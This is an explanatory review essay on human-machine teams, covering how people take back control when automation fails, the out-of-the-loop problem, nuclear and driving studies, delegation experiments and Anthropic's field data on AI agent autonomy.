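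Human pairs and human-machine pairs both fell short of what their members should have achieved together, whatever their instructions. Human pairs had a smaller shortfall when they collaborated than when they competed, but collaborating helped less with a machine partner. The type of machine made no detectable difference, although two of the three types used calculations designed to play close to the theoretical ideal and the third had learned by trial and error.

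The researchers expected human pairs to outperform mixed ones and both to get worse as the number of balls rose. They did not predict that one kind of pair would decline faster. Their main findings concern collaboration and competition, and don't establish that the gap between human and mixed pairs widened with workload. An age difference also weakens the comparison. People in the mixed pairs were on average seven years older than those in the human pairs (41.8 against 34.8), which could affect their scores in an arcade game.

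The players also couldn't communicate directly. This simplifies the comparison, because all-human teams can't gain an advantage by talking, but it also removes something human teams do well. In the drone simulation, people seemed to benefit from passing on information before anyone asked for it. Results from a game without messages could therefore understate the advantage of having a human partner.

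In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey varied uncertainty instead of the number of elements. Teams of three people controlled nine simulated vehicles on a search-and-rescue mission. A scouting vehicle had to identify each new contact as a friend or a threat, and another vehicle then delivered aid or neutralised the threat. The vehicles travelled by themselves once an operator assigned them, but people carried out the tasks on arrival.

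Every mission in the first experiment had 16 contacts. A new one appeared every 30 seconds in the steady condition, while they came in two waves in the erratic condition. The surroundings had the same number of elements in both conditions, so any difference between them would come from timing.

Ten teams worked under two structures. In functional teams, each operator controlled all the vehicles of one type and did one kind of job. In divisional teams, each operator controlled one vehicle of each type and could handle any contact from start to finish. Functional teams were faster when tasks arrived steadily, while divisional teams were faster when they arrived erratically. A specialist can become a bottleneck when many similar tasks arrive at once, whereas a generalist can take whatever task is waiting.

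The chapter reports that functional teams had a significant overall advantage in this experiment, with F(1, 24) = 1.484 and p < 0.01, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.24. There is stronger support for the finding that the better team structure depended on whether arrivals were steady or erratic, with F(1, 24) = 10.47, which would be significant by the usual standards.

Divisional teams wasted effort because their members didn't know what the others were doing. They assigned two vehicles to the same contact an average of 16.7 times per mission, compared with 9.8 in functional teams. In one mission, an operator sent vehicles towards four contacts that his teammates had already claimed. All three of his vehicles ended up idle while another contact had nobody assigned to it.

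In a second experiment, 24 divisional teams tried displays that showed which contacts nobody had claimed. Without these displays, they took an average of 292 seconds to deal with a contact. With both a list and changed map icons, they took 242 seconds, about 17 per cent less. They also sent 5 messages per mission instead of nearly 14, and their workload score fell from 49.8 to 45.9.

Erratic arrivals led to more duplicated assignments and more time spent watching teammates' vehicles. But they didn't significantly affect how long contacts took, and the displays didn't help significantly more in erratic conditions than in steady ones. With only 12 teams in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

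All of these teams combined people with vehicles, so the study cannot compare mixed teams with all-human ones. It is relevant because the same people and machines coped differently with uncertainty depending on how they divided the work and what they could see. When a mixed team does badly in a complex environment, the cause may be that its people coordinate poorly. Giving them more of the machines' decisions would not fix that, and could make it worse by leaving them less time to check what everyone else was doing.

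*When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026) separates the effect of having a machine on a search-and-rescue team from the effect of the machine's competence. Forty-two people worked in pairs, one as mission commander and the other as safety officer. The pairs searched a virtual building for victims with a navigator who was sometimes a person and sometimes a robot. A trained researcher played the human navigator, and the research team controlled the robot behind the scenes so that both navigators performed equally well.

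The commanders' brain activity suggested that working with the robot impaired their social cognition, the mental work of understanding teammates. The safety officers, who were less involved with the navigator, did not show this effect. Trust in the team was similar with either navigator, and people did not report a heavier workload with the robot. Teammates' brain activity was more synchronised when the navigator was a robot.

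Greater synchrony isn't necessarily an advantage. Spenceley and Mehta note that teammates may synchronise on a shared distraction as well as on the task. Their findings suggest that a machine can change how people work together even when it does the job as well as a person. But the experiment compared navigators rather than buildings of different complexity, so it doesn't show whether that change grows with complexity. If a robot imposes the same extra mental work in every building, mixed teams could be at a disadvantage in all of them without falling further behind in the complex ones.

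### When a team has to reorganise

The strongest reason to expect the gap to widen comes from research on surprises. In a 2018 study by Grimm and colleagues, included in O'Neill and colleagues' review, human teams reorganised and adapted better than mixed teams. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026), a review of 51 publications on teams in shipping and similar work, reports that people in automated environments may rely on the automation too much or too little, give too much weight to the first information they receive, and favour whatever supports their assumptions. This can leave them too inflexible to adapt to complex situations. Josten takes this point from earlier work, and it concerns people's use of automation, so it doesn't by itself show that all-human teams adapt better.

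Mixed teams may also adapt less well because they vary their coordination too little. O'Neill and colleagues describe a study by Demir and colleagues in which mixed teams varied their coordination least and ordinary human teams varied it most. All-human teams with an expert in one role fell in between and performed best. They kept to a stable routine when it worked and changed it when the situation required. A mixed team may therefore do well while its usual exchange of messages suits the mission, then fail when somebody needs information that the agent never normally sends.

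Human teams can also become stuck. Josten discusses the Norwegian warship Helge Ingstad, which collided with the tanker Sola TS in 2018, and suggests that the people on the bridge had misread the situation and kept looking for information that confirmed their view. Replacing an agent with a person therefore does not guarantee that a team will adapt. In Demir and colleagues' study, the successful teams had an expert, and ordinary human teams did less well even though they varied their coordination more.

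Surprises can happen even in simple environments. If a radio link fails in a warehouse with two robots, the dispatcher and the robots must change how they work together, just as they would with forty robots. Complexity matters here only if it makes such events more frequent or harder to handle. An experiment that adds more of the usual targets tests whether a team can keep up with the extra work, but it doesn't test whether the team can reorganise after a surprise.

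The cost rule from the start of the section shows why the frequency of surprises matters. Suppose the machine errs in 1 per cent of routine decisions and 60 per cent of those that involve surprises, while the dispatcher errs in 3 per cent and 25 per cent respectively. With the same costs as before, the dispatcher should make every decision only if more than about 8 per cent of them involve surprises.

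If 2 per cent of decisions involve surprises, the machine's average loss is about 2.2 per decision and the dispatcher's is about 4.4. The average would fall to 1.5 if the machine handled the routine decisions and the dispatcher handled the surprises. For this to work, someone or something has to recognise each surprise in time, and the dispatcher has to be ready to respond.

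## Whether a person can take control back in a complex situation

Handing unexpected situations to the dispatcher helps only if she can deal with them when they arise. The claim that people should delegate in simple conditions and take control as complexity rises also depends on people being able to do this. Someone who has been watching a machine, or doing other work, has to start making decisions just when those decisions become hardest.

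The main obstacle is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor a process instead of running it lose awareness and skill. Awareness can go within seconds. A driver who reads a message while the car steers itself no longer knows whether the next lane is free. Skill fades over months or years, as when an operator rarely runs the plant by hand. Either loss can spoil a takeover, since an expert who has just looked away doesn't know what is happening now, and a trainee who watches every reading may not know how to respond.

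### How monitoring undermines a takeover

In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper mainly about industrial process plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that watching an automatic system prepares operators poorly for taking over from it. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who often has to watch the system and take over if it fails.

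Manual skill suffers first. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, whereas beginners overcorrect and make the reading swing back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has only monitored a plant for years may control it like a beginner again. If a reading swings after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her corrections.

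Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching can't replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

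A person who takes over also needs to know the current state of the process. An operator in control knows the readings, and she has also predicted what will happen next and decided what she will do about it. Building up this understanding takes time, and some operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm starts without that preparation.

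When an operator has to intervene in an automatic system, something has probably gone wrong already, and the usual actions may not work. She should therefore be more skilled and less busy than normal, but monitoring the system has weakened her skills, and the emergency gives her more to do.

Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can signal problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller may keep the level normal by letting in more and more water, until the inlet is fully open and the level suddenly drops.

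None of this requires a complex environment. An operator could lose touch with a single boiler. Complexity matters because it affects how long a takeover lasts. A takeover succeeds only if the person can notice the problem, understand it and act before the damage is done:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time available

Suppose the routing program fails and the queue at the lift will block the main aisle in two minutes. If the dispatcher needs five seconds to check each robot, she can check four in 20 seconds, but forty would take her 200 seconds, and the aisle would be blocked before she finished. If the queue grew faster, she would have even less time. Steering all forty robots herself from the start wouldn't have helped, because she couldn't have kept up with them.

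Operators may also experience complexity and speed differently. Bainbridge described a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979) in which operators of highly complex processes tended to have low stress and good health, while operators of fast-changing processes tended to have high stress and poor health. These correlations concern everyday work, not emergencies, and Bainbridge warned that she was greatly simplifying them. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a complicated plant is harder on its operators than a fast one.

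### Performance before and after a failure

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested how people recover from automation failures. They split a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They varied whether the person, the computer or both performed each function. Thirty people worked through simulations in which the automation failed several times.

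In the experiment, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. This fits Bainbridge's account of how skills fade, although the loss appeared during the experiment rather than over years.

By contrast, when the computer selected the option, people had a lighter workload and better situation awareness, meaning they better understood what was happening, what it meant and what would follow. Performance improved only slightly. Handing over a decision therefore doesn't always reduce a person's awareness, perhaps because she has more attention left for the displays. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

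Other researchers have looked for a general pattern across such experiments. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation should improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. They compare this to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine does more within a stage of a task or takes over a later stage, such as deciding as well as analysing.

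They had tested this in the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning later criticised. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means results always rose with automation, −1 means they always fell, and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
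|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

All the results except the one for workload were statistically significant, but the correlations don't show how large the losses were. The researchers counted two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly, so a small but consistent drop in performance could produce the same −1 as a large one. Endsley and Kaber's experiment contributed a correlation of almost zero for performance after a breakdown. Recovery in their task depended on which function people had given up, and a single ranking from less to more automation doesn't capture that.

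The trade-off seemed much sharper when automation went from helping people analyse a situation to selecting what to do. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. People who choose their own actions may keep a better picture of the situation, which would help them if they had to take over. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so there is little evidence for the second figure. It is also hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's finding that awareness improved when the computer made the selection.

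How much a company should automate depends on how often the machine fails, as well as on how steep the trade-off is. Suppose automated routing saves 2 per decision when it works and costs 50 when it fails, because the dispatcher takes over badly. If it fails once in 100 decisions, the company gains about 1.5 per decision on average. If a busier warehouse makes it fail ten times in 100, the company loses 3.2 per decision. Added complexity can therefore make a system not worth using, even if each takeover is no harder than before.

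### Drivers who have stopped watching the road

Whether a driver can take control back depends largely on what they do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of experiments, compared systems that only keep a car's distance with systems that do much more of the driving. With both kinds of system, drivers who did other things had less situation awareness than in manual driving. But a driver using adaptive cruise control still has to attend to the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can turn to something else entirely. The driver of the more automated car is therefore more likely not to be watching when they have to take over.

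Results for cars between these extremes have been less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine studies of partly automated driving in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, and described the existing findings as mixed. In some studies partial automation gave drivers an unsuitable mental workload, while in others their workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road far more often with the system on, but this also varied.

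Researchers can test the effect of complexity directly in a driving simulator by asking drivers to make the same takeover on an empty motorway and in dense traffic. Any driver would find it harder to avoid a broken-down lorry when the next lane is full, so researchers would also need to check whether traffic worsened the performance of drivers taking back control more than that of drivers who had been steering all along.

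### The nuclear control room

Most experiments on the trade-off used students, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked for the same losses among people who run nuclear plants. They reanalysed four simulator studies from 1998 to 2009 in a presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses in performance were absent from the 2009 study, although the researchers found 17 probable cases of the out-of-the-loop problem. The study seemed well suited to finding the problem. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half its full reactor power, and operators who had never worked with automation that actively controlled a whole plant stepped in when systems failed. The researchers looked for losses of awareness and poor performance in video and simulator logs and interviewed the crews. An expert also marked the moments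 when a crew seemed to lose touch with the plant. The study varied the complexity of the scenarios, but it also changed staffing, displays and the transparency of the automation, so the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate.

The 1998 study presented a different difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate how automated six realistic scenarios had been, using the number of automatic devices that acted and how long they were active, but different formulas could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios. In a real plant, the amount of automation changes along with the work, so an experiment may not be able to vary automation separately.

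The two studies from 2002 were more controlled and were about software that helps people carry out written procedures. In one, automated procedures made routine work significantly more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or how people handled failures. Most participants were apparently engineers who worked alone, and judging by the statistics, the sample was very small.

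*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) became the centre of a dispute. Licensed operating crews ran test procedures on a full simulator of a nuclear plant, by hand and with three degrees of software support. Situation awareness improved as the software did more, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how crews dealt with failures. They advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple work to complex work.

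The crews differed from the students in several ways that could have protected them. They had years of training, so a short spell of monitoring would hardly weaken their skills. They worked in teams and could check one another. They also understood the plant, and the procedure set out what should happen next. Because the crews had all these advantages at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered, or whether an expert working alone would do as well.

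Wickens and colleagues had five objections:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, and the support software kept working. A proper test would have made the software fail or give wrong advice.
- To measure awareness, the researchers asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
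- The operators' own ratings pointed the other way. They reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as the software did more.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures.

The objection about the valve is strong on whether people can replace a failed machine, because a crew with working software has much less to take over. It is weaker on whether automation makes people slow to notice problems, because a real operator has to notice faults in the plant as well as in the software.

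The objection that eight crews are too few is hard to dismiss. With that number, a comparison of two conditions has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between them, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. All the scenarios also involved some kind of stuck valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect another, whereas a real takeover may follow months in which nothing has gone wrong.

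Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that their sceptical conclusions stood and that evidence for the trade-off in complex work was lacking. They seem to be right about the lack of evidence, since Wickens and colleagues themselves called it an open question whether the trade-off applies to complex systems in real workplaces. Wickens and colleagues noted that aviation accident reports often cite factors of this kind, but these reports describe takeovers that failed and leave out the many that succeeded. Such reports show that experienced pilots can lose track of what a complex aircraft is doing, but not how often this happens or whether complexity makes it more likely.

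The nuclear studies weaken the general claim that people become helpless as automation increases. They don't show that a person can take over a complex task from a machine that has stopped working, because no one in the experiment with licensed crews had to do this.

### Systems that are reliable, but not reliable enough

People tend to check a machine less the more reliable it seems. They stay alert when a program is obviously flawed, and they don't need to check one that hardly ever errs. The dangerous programs are those in between, which make mistakes too rarely to keep people alert but often enough that a person still needs to catch them. Some researchers conclude that nobody should hand a high-stakes decision to such a program.

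The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for 1,000 decisions, 25 of which the dispatcher would get wrong if she worked alone.

| Program | Mistakes by the program | Share the dispatcher catches | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously flawed | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Mostly reliable | 40 | 25% | 30 |
| Nearly perfect | 5 | 0% | 5 |

The company's results get worse when it replaces the flawed program with the mostly reliable one. A manager who assumed that the dispatcher would still catch 80 per cent of the mistakes would have expected only eight to remain. It is safer to assume that the dispatcher will catch none, in which case the program should make the decision only if it does better alone than she does. Supporters of the argument want it to outperform a skilled person by a clear margin.

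Complexity makes it harder to take control back because the same program can be nearly perfect in one setting and only mostly reliable in another. Suppose a dispatcher uses a program that makes five mistakes per 1,000 decisions on quiet days and 40 on busy ones. On quiet days she learns, correctly, that she doesn't need to check its decisions. If she doesn't check on busy days either, all 40 mistakes get through, which is worse than if she had done the work alone. Delegating in simple conditions could therefore make people worse at noticing when conditions become more complex.

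The argument still allows some automation that isn't nearly perfect. A weak program may be worth using if it uses information that a person doesn't have and everyone can see that it is weak. A designer can also break a decision into parts, automate the ones that a machine does almost perfectly and leave the others to a person. Splitting the decision doesn't help if the automated part is only mostly reliable, because people then concentrate on their own part and neglect the machine's.

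Experiments are needed to determine how quickly people stop checking, which may differ between groups. The desert missions described earlier support the argument, because participants left the most mistakes uncorrected when the agents no longer needed approval. The nuclear crews may be a counterexample, but their software never misled them.

### Which handovers can work

Bainbridge sorted failures by how much time they leave for a response. An operator can take over manually if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. She wrote that nobody should build the process if the automatic response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures in between, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised on a realistic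 simulator until they can perform them without thinking.

This rules out the most obvious way to keep a person in control, in which they watch a machine while conditions are simple and take over within seconds when conditions become complex. Where stopping is simple and causes little disruption, the machine can stop and wait. A delivery robot can stop at the kerb for ten minutes, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and forty robots that all stop at once may block the way out of a building.

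Regular practice can slow the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. She argued that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice at work. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems.

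Better displays may help with awareness. According to a presentation published by NASA, transparency can reduce the problems that follow when highly automated systems fail, because it supports awareness. In the warehouse, a display might show why the program sent six robots to the same lift, so that the dispatcher doesn't have to check all forty to find out. Bainbridge warned, however, that an operator who always works with a computer's displays may struggle if an emergency makes them unavailable. Shared control keeps the person active throughout, so they don't have to take control back, but it requires their constant attention.

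A person can also take over only part of the work. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath and Young (1981) in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots planned more deeply with the autopilot on when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because they didn't also have to fly it. When the weather was the problem, they planned less deeply, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it. When the burst pipe floods two aisles, the dispatcher would likewise do better to take over only the robots in those aisles and leave the rest to the program.

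The claim that people can take back control is strongest when they can see complexity coming. A fighter pilot who knows where the enemy's air defences begin can take back decisions from the drone several minutes earlier, while the situation is still simple enough to learn, much as the plant operators did by arriving before their shift. The pilot cannot take over early if a missile launcher appears that nobody knew about.

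## What people choose to delegate as tasks get more complex

The claim that people may delegate more in simple conditions is advice about who should decide. If it also described what people do, we would expect the dispatcher to leave the robots alone on a quiet night and make more of their decisions herself as the warehouse fills up. The evidence on this is limited and mixed. Strunk, Banh and colleagues (2024), in *To delegate or not to delegate*, compiled 26 articles on delegation to systems that can act for their users, and described research on what drives these decisions as still at an early stage.

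### Job offers, diagnoses and lotteries

In *Me or information technology?*, Schneider and Leyer (2019) asked 310 people to imagine choosing between job offers. Participants saw the advantages and disadvantages of each offer and could choose for themselves or let an algorithm choose. They learned that the algorithm could pick the objectively best offer for them, according to a summary from the journal's publisher, *Study examines individuals' willingness to use artificial intelligence in career choices* (2019).

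The complexity of a choice did not affect people's willingness to delegate it, but people with low situation awareness were more likely to do so. A person's grasp of a situation can matter more than the number of parts in it. For example, an experienced dispatcher may follow forty robots more easily than a newcomer follows four. The finding about situation awareness is worrying because the people most willing to delegate the choice were also the least able to notice a bad decision.

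Participants were promised a perfect algorithm, which removed the fear that the machine would get it wrong, a common reason for keeping a complex decision. They also did not have to take the job the algorithm picked. The experiment therefore measured stated willingness to delegate under unusually favourable conditions.

Gante and Angelopoulos (2024), in *Delegation Paradox*, interpret earlier research as showing that experts are reluctant to delegate simple tasks to algorithms but more willing to delegate complex ones, which runs counter to the claim. Their short theoretical paper offers propositions for others to test and no new data. It draws on research into algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm even though it does better than a person, and algorithm appreciation, in which they prefer its judgement. The two could be compatible if aversion prevails on simple tasks and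 appreciation on complex ones, but the cause of the shift would still need to be explained.

Time may be part of the explanation. If the dispatcher needs three minutes to tell a program what she wants, she won't hand over a two-minute job, but she may well hand over a forty-minute one. She would then delegate complex tasks more often than simple ones, even if she thought the program was equally good at both.

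Some research on algorithm aversion fits the pattern. *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024) cites Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) for the finding that people are less reluctant to use algorithms when a task is more complex and difficult, and Jung and Seiter (2021) for a similar effect of time pressure. It reports both findings for people in general, so neither shows that experts behave this way.

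Their own experiment kept the task the same but made it more complex to choose who should do it. They asked 200 students who should assess a cancer patient's test results. Doctors were right in 60 per cent of cases and computer programs in 70 per cent, and each student earned €4 if the chosen assessor was right. When students chose between one doctor and one program, 67 per cent picked the program. When they chose among three of each, 56 per cent picked a program, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

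Women chose a program less often when there were six options (47 per cent, against 70 per cent otherwise), while men's choices hardly changed. The researchers had expected women to choose programs more often with six options. The difference between the effects for women and men is also not statistically significant on a simple calculation from the published counts (p is about 0.09), so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

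### Investors who paid to avoid deciding

Complexity had a clearer effect when people could delegate to other people. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, ran two online experiments with 789 participants, who chose between lotteries for real money. For a fee of 10 pence or £1, they could copy the choice of an earlier participant, picked from a panel of five. Each participant faced three kinds of task:

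- In the trivial task, two lotteries offered the same prizes, but one paid the larger prize on heads and the other on tails. Neither choice was better.
- In the simple task, there were six lotteries, two of which were worse than another on the list.
- In the complex task, participants divided 100 units among six lotteries with sliders.

The table gives the results of the first experiment, which had 589 participants. The shares are averages over its six groups. The losses are estimates of what people gave up through inconsistent or plainly inferior choices, so they are an upper limit on what a perfect adviser could have gained for them.

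| Task | Share who delegated | Median loss from the investor's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 50% | None possible |
| Simple | 51% | 14 to 25 pence |
| Complex | 62% | 7 to 8 pence |

People delegated the complex task about 11 percentage points more often than the simple or trivial one, although mistakes in the complex task typically cost them less than mistakes in the simple task. About 61 per cent of those facing a £1 fee agreed to pay it in the complex task, although none of them lost more than 39 pence through mistakes there. Half of the participants delegated even the trivial task, where an adviser couldn't help. Freer and colleagues attribute this to blame shifting, a term they use broadly for any wish to avoid making a decision oneself.

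The second experiment tested whether people delegated just to save effort. Its 200 participants had to complete each task before they could delegate it. Participants delegated about 7 points less often than the comparable groups in the first experiment, but the difference was only marginally significant. In the combined data, people still delegated the complex task about 10 points more often than the trivial one.

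There could also be an effect of this size for job offers that Schneider and Leyer did not detect. If they had compared two groups of 155 people, they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 16 points or more.

It is less clear whether the investors would have treated a machine the same way. In *ME, YOU OR AI?*, Leyer and Schneider (2019) found that people were less likely to delegate a strategic decision to AI than to another person. But Freer and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Holzmeister and colleagues (2022) in which investors delegated to an algorithm more often than to human experts. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from the Swiss research institute TWI, describes a lottery experiment in which most people delegated from the start to an algorithm that maximised the expected payout. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried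 to choose what they would have chosen themselves. People may be willing to leave a calculation to a machine but still want to make strategic decisions themselves or leave them to another person.

### Decisions that people take back

In all these experiments, people decided whether to hand a task over. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) instead let software agents divide up the decisions in a firefighting simulation and recorded when people overruled them. Each of the 72 participants searched a burning building for victims with one agent and then with another. The agents made the less morally sensitive decisions themselves and passed the rest to the participant, who could always take a decision from the agent or give one back.

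The agents predicted moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas that the researchers built with the Rotterdam fire brigade and a survey of 54 people. When the temperature was above the safety limit and a victim was far from the source of the fire, for example, the sensitivity of sending in firefighters to rescue the victim was

M = 6.47 − 0.050 · R

where R is the number of minutes before the building might collapse. One agent passed on decisions that scored above 3.5 and the other only those above 5. With 40 minutes left, M is about 4.5, so the less autonomous agent would ask the participant and the more autonomous one would decide alone. With 20 minutes left, M is about 5.5, and both would ask.

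Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, seeing it as more ethical and sincere. They also agreed more with how it allocated decisions and, with it, scored higher on a combined measure of meaningful human control. Their trust in competence did not differ significantly between the agents.

Verhagen and colleagues also varied how the agents explained each allocation. A third of the participants received no extra information, a third saw how much each feature of the situation contributed to the score, and a third saw the possible consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions. With the more autonomous agent, they took back increasingly more as the score rose above about 4.1, which didn't happen with the other explanations. Like the result about job offers, this suggests that people sometimes delegate because they don't see what depends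 on the decision.

The evidence for this preference for involvement is limited. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents, although one agent passed 71 per cent of decisions to participants and the other passed 19 per cent. Among those who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent and 11 preferred the more autonomous one. The agents' autonomy had no detectable effect on the share of victims rescued, but most participants rescued everyone, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

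The experiment varied moral sensitivity, not complexity. The rescue formula would give the same score for a building with 14 offices as for one with 140. The results support the idea that people want to make decisions with serious consequences themselves.

### What users of AI agents do

Field data, however, show less human involvement in more complex tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers customers who build agents on the company's Claude models and users of Claude Code, its programming agent. For customers' agents, it analyses tool calls, the single actions in which an agent runs code, sends a message or uses some other tool. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of these calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security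 flaws without help.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and Claude rated both task complexity and human involvement. When the company checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no one was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The two percentages are therefore upper limits. If Claude made this mistake more often on one kind of task, the difference between the percentages would also be inaccurate.

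Measuring human involvement by the step also affects the result. If the dispatcher approves a plan at the start of every job and checks the result at the end, she is involved in 50 per cent of the steps on a four-step job but 5 per cent on a forty-step job, although she has two chances to intervene in each. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also suggests that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

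In Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, people interrupted the agent more often as goals became more complex. The agent's requests for clarification increased even faster, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

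These users were delegating more while still exercising control. This works well in programming because people can test code before they release it. Claude judged only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls by customers' agents to be irreversible, so the figures are weak evidence of how people would delegate decisions they couldn't undo.

People also keep some kinds of decision and hand over others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. This is compatible with Schneider and Leyer's finding that participants delegated more when they understood less, because Schneider and Leyer asked whether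 people would hand over a decision at all, whereas everyone in the Claude Code sessions had already chosen to use an agent.

Expert sessions were also more than twice as likely as novice ones to end in success backed by firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests. Claude rated expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. A session that went smoothly for other reasons could therefore have made its user look more expert.

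### Motives for delegating and the quality of the choice

Several motives could make people delegate more as tasks become more complex, and each could also lead them to delegate badly. Saving effort is a sensible motive when a person's time is valuable, but it isn't evidence that the machine will do the job well. The wish to avoid blame applies even to trivial tasks, as the investors showed. It can also be a reason to include a person in a process. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, DeepMind researchers warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without real control is included in a chain of delegation so that someone can be held liable.

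Trust leads to good delegation only if it rests on the right information. When Freer and colleagues showed investors how well each panel member made decisions but hid past earnings, over 90 per cent of those who delegated picked a good decision-maker. When they showed both, about half picked someone with a poor rating for decision quality but high earnings, even though those earnings were mostly luck.

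People who can't check a machine's work may delegate because they see no alternative. In records of use, they look the same as people who have tested the machine for months and know it to be reliable.

People can also delegate too little. In the cancer experiment, 38.5 per cent of students chose a doctor even though every program had a better record. This choice reduced their expected payment from €2.80 to €2.40.

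How often people delegate tells us little about how well they choose what to delegate. Suppose a program errs on 10 per cent of one group of 60 complex decisions and 30 per cent of another group of 40, while a human dispatcher's error rates are the reverse. If the dispatcher delegates 60 of the 100 decisions, the total number of errors will depend on which 60 they are.

| Who decides | Expected mistakes in 100 decisions |
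|---|---|
| The dispatcher decides everything | 22 |
| The program decides everything | 18 |
| The dispatcher hands over 60 decisions at random | About 20 |
| The dispatcher hands over the 60 that suit the program | 10 |

In the last two rows, the dispatcher delegates equally often but makes about twice as many mistakes in one as in the other. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how she and the program would each have done on the same decisions. They could find out by randomly assigning some decisions to her or the program, regardless of which she would have preferred.

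## Driverless cars and surgical robots as test cases

Driverless taxis allow a close, though not exact, comparison of people and machines doing the same work, because they carry passengers on streets where people also drive. There is much less evidence from surgery. Engineers in both fields started with simple settings and moved to more complex ones, so both fields can be used to check whether people had to take back control as complexity increased.

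### Limiting complexity in advance

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds, hours and kinds of weather. A taxi company might restrict its cars to the mapped streets of one city and keep them in the depot when it snows. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs what engineers call Level 4 vehicles. As ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains, these do all the driving without human supervision, but only in certain places and conditions. (This classification is specific to vehicles and differs from the ten-level scale of automation.)

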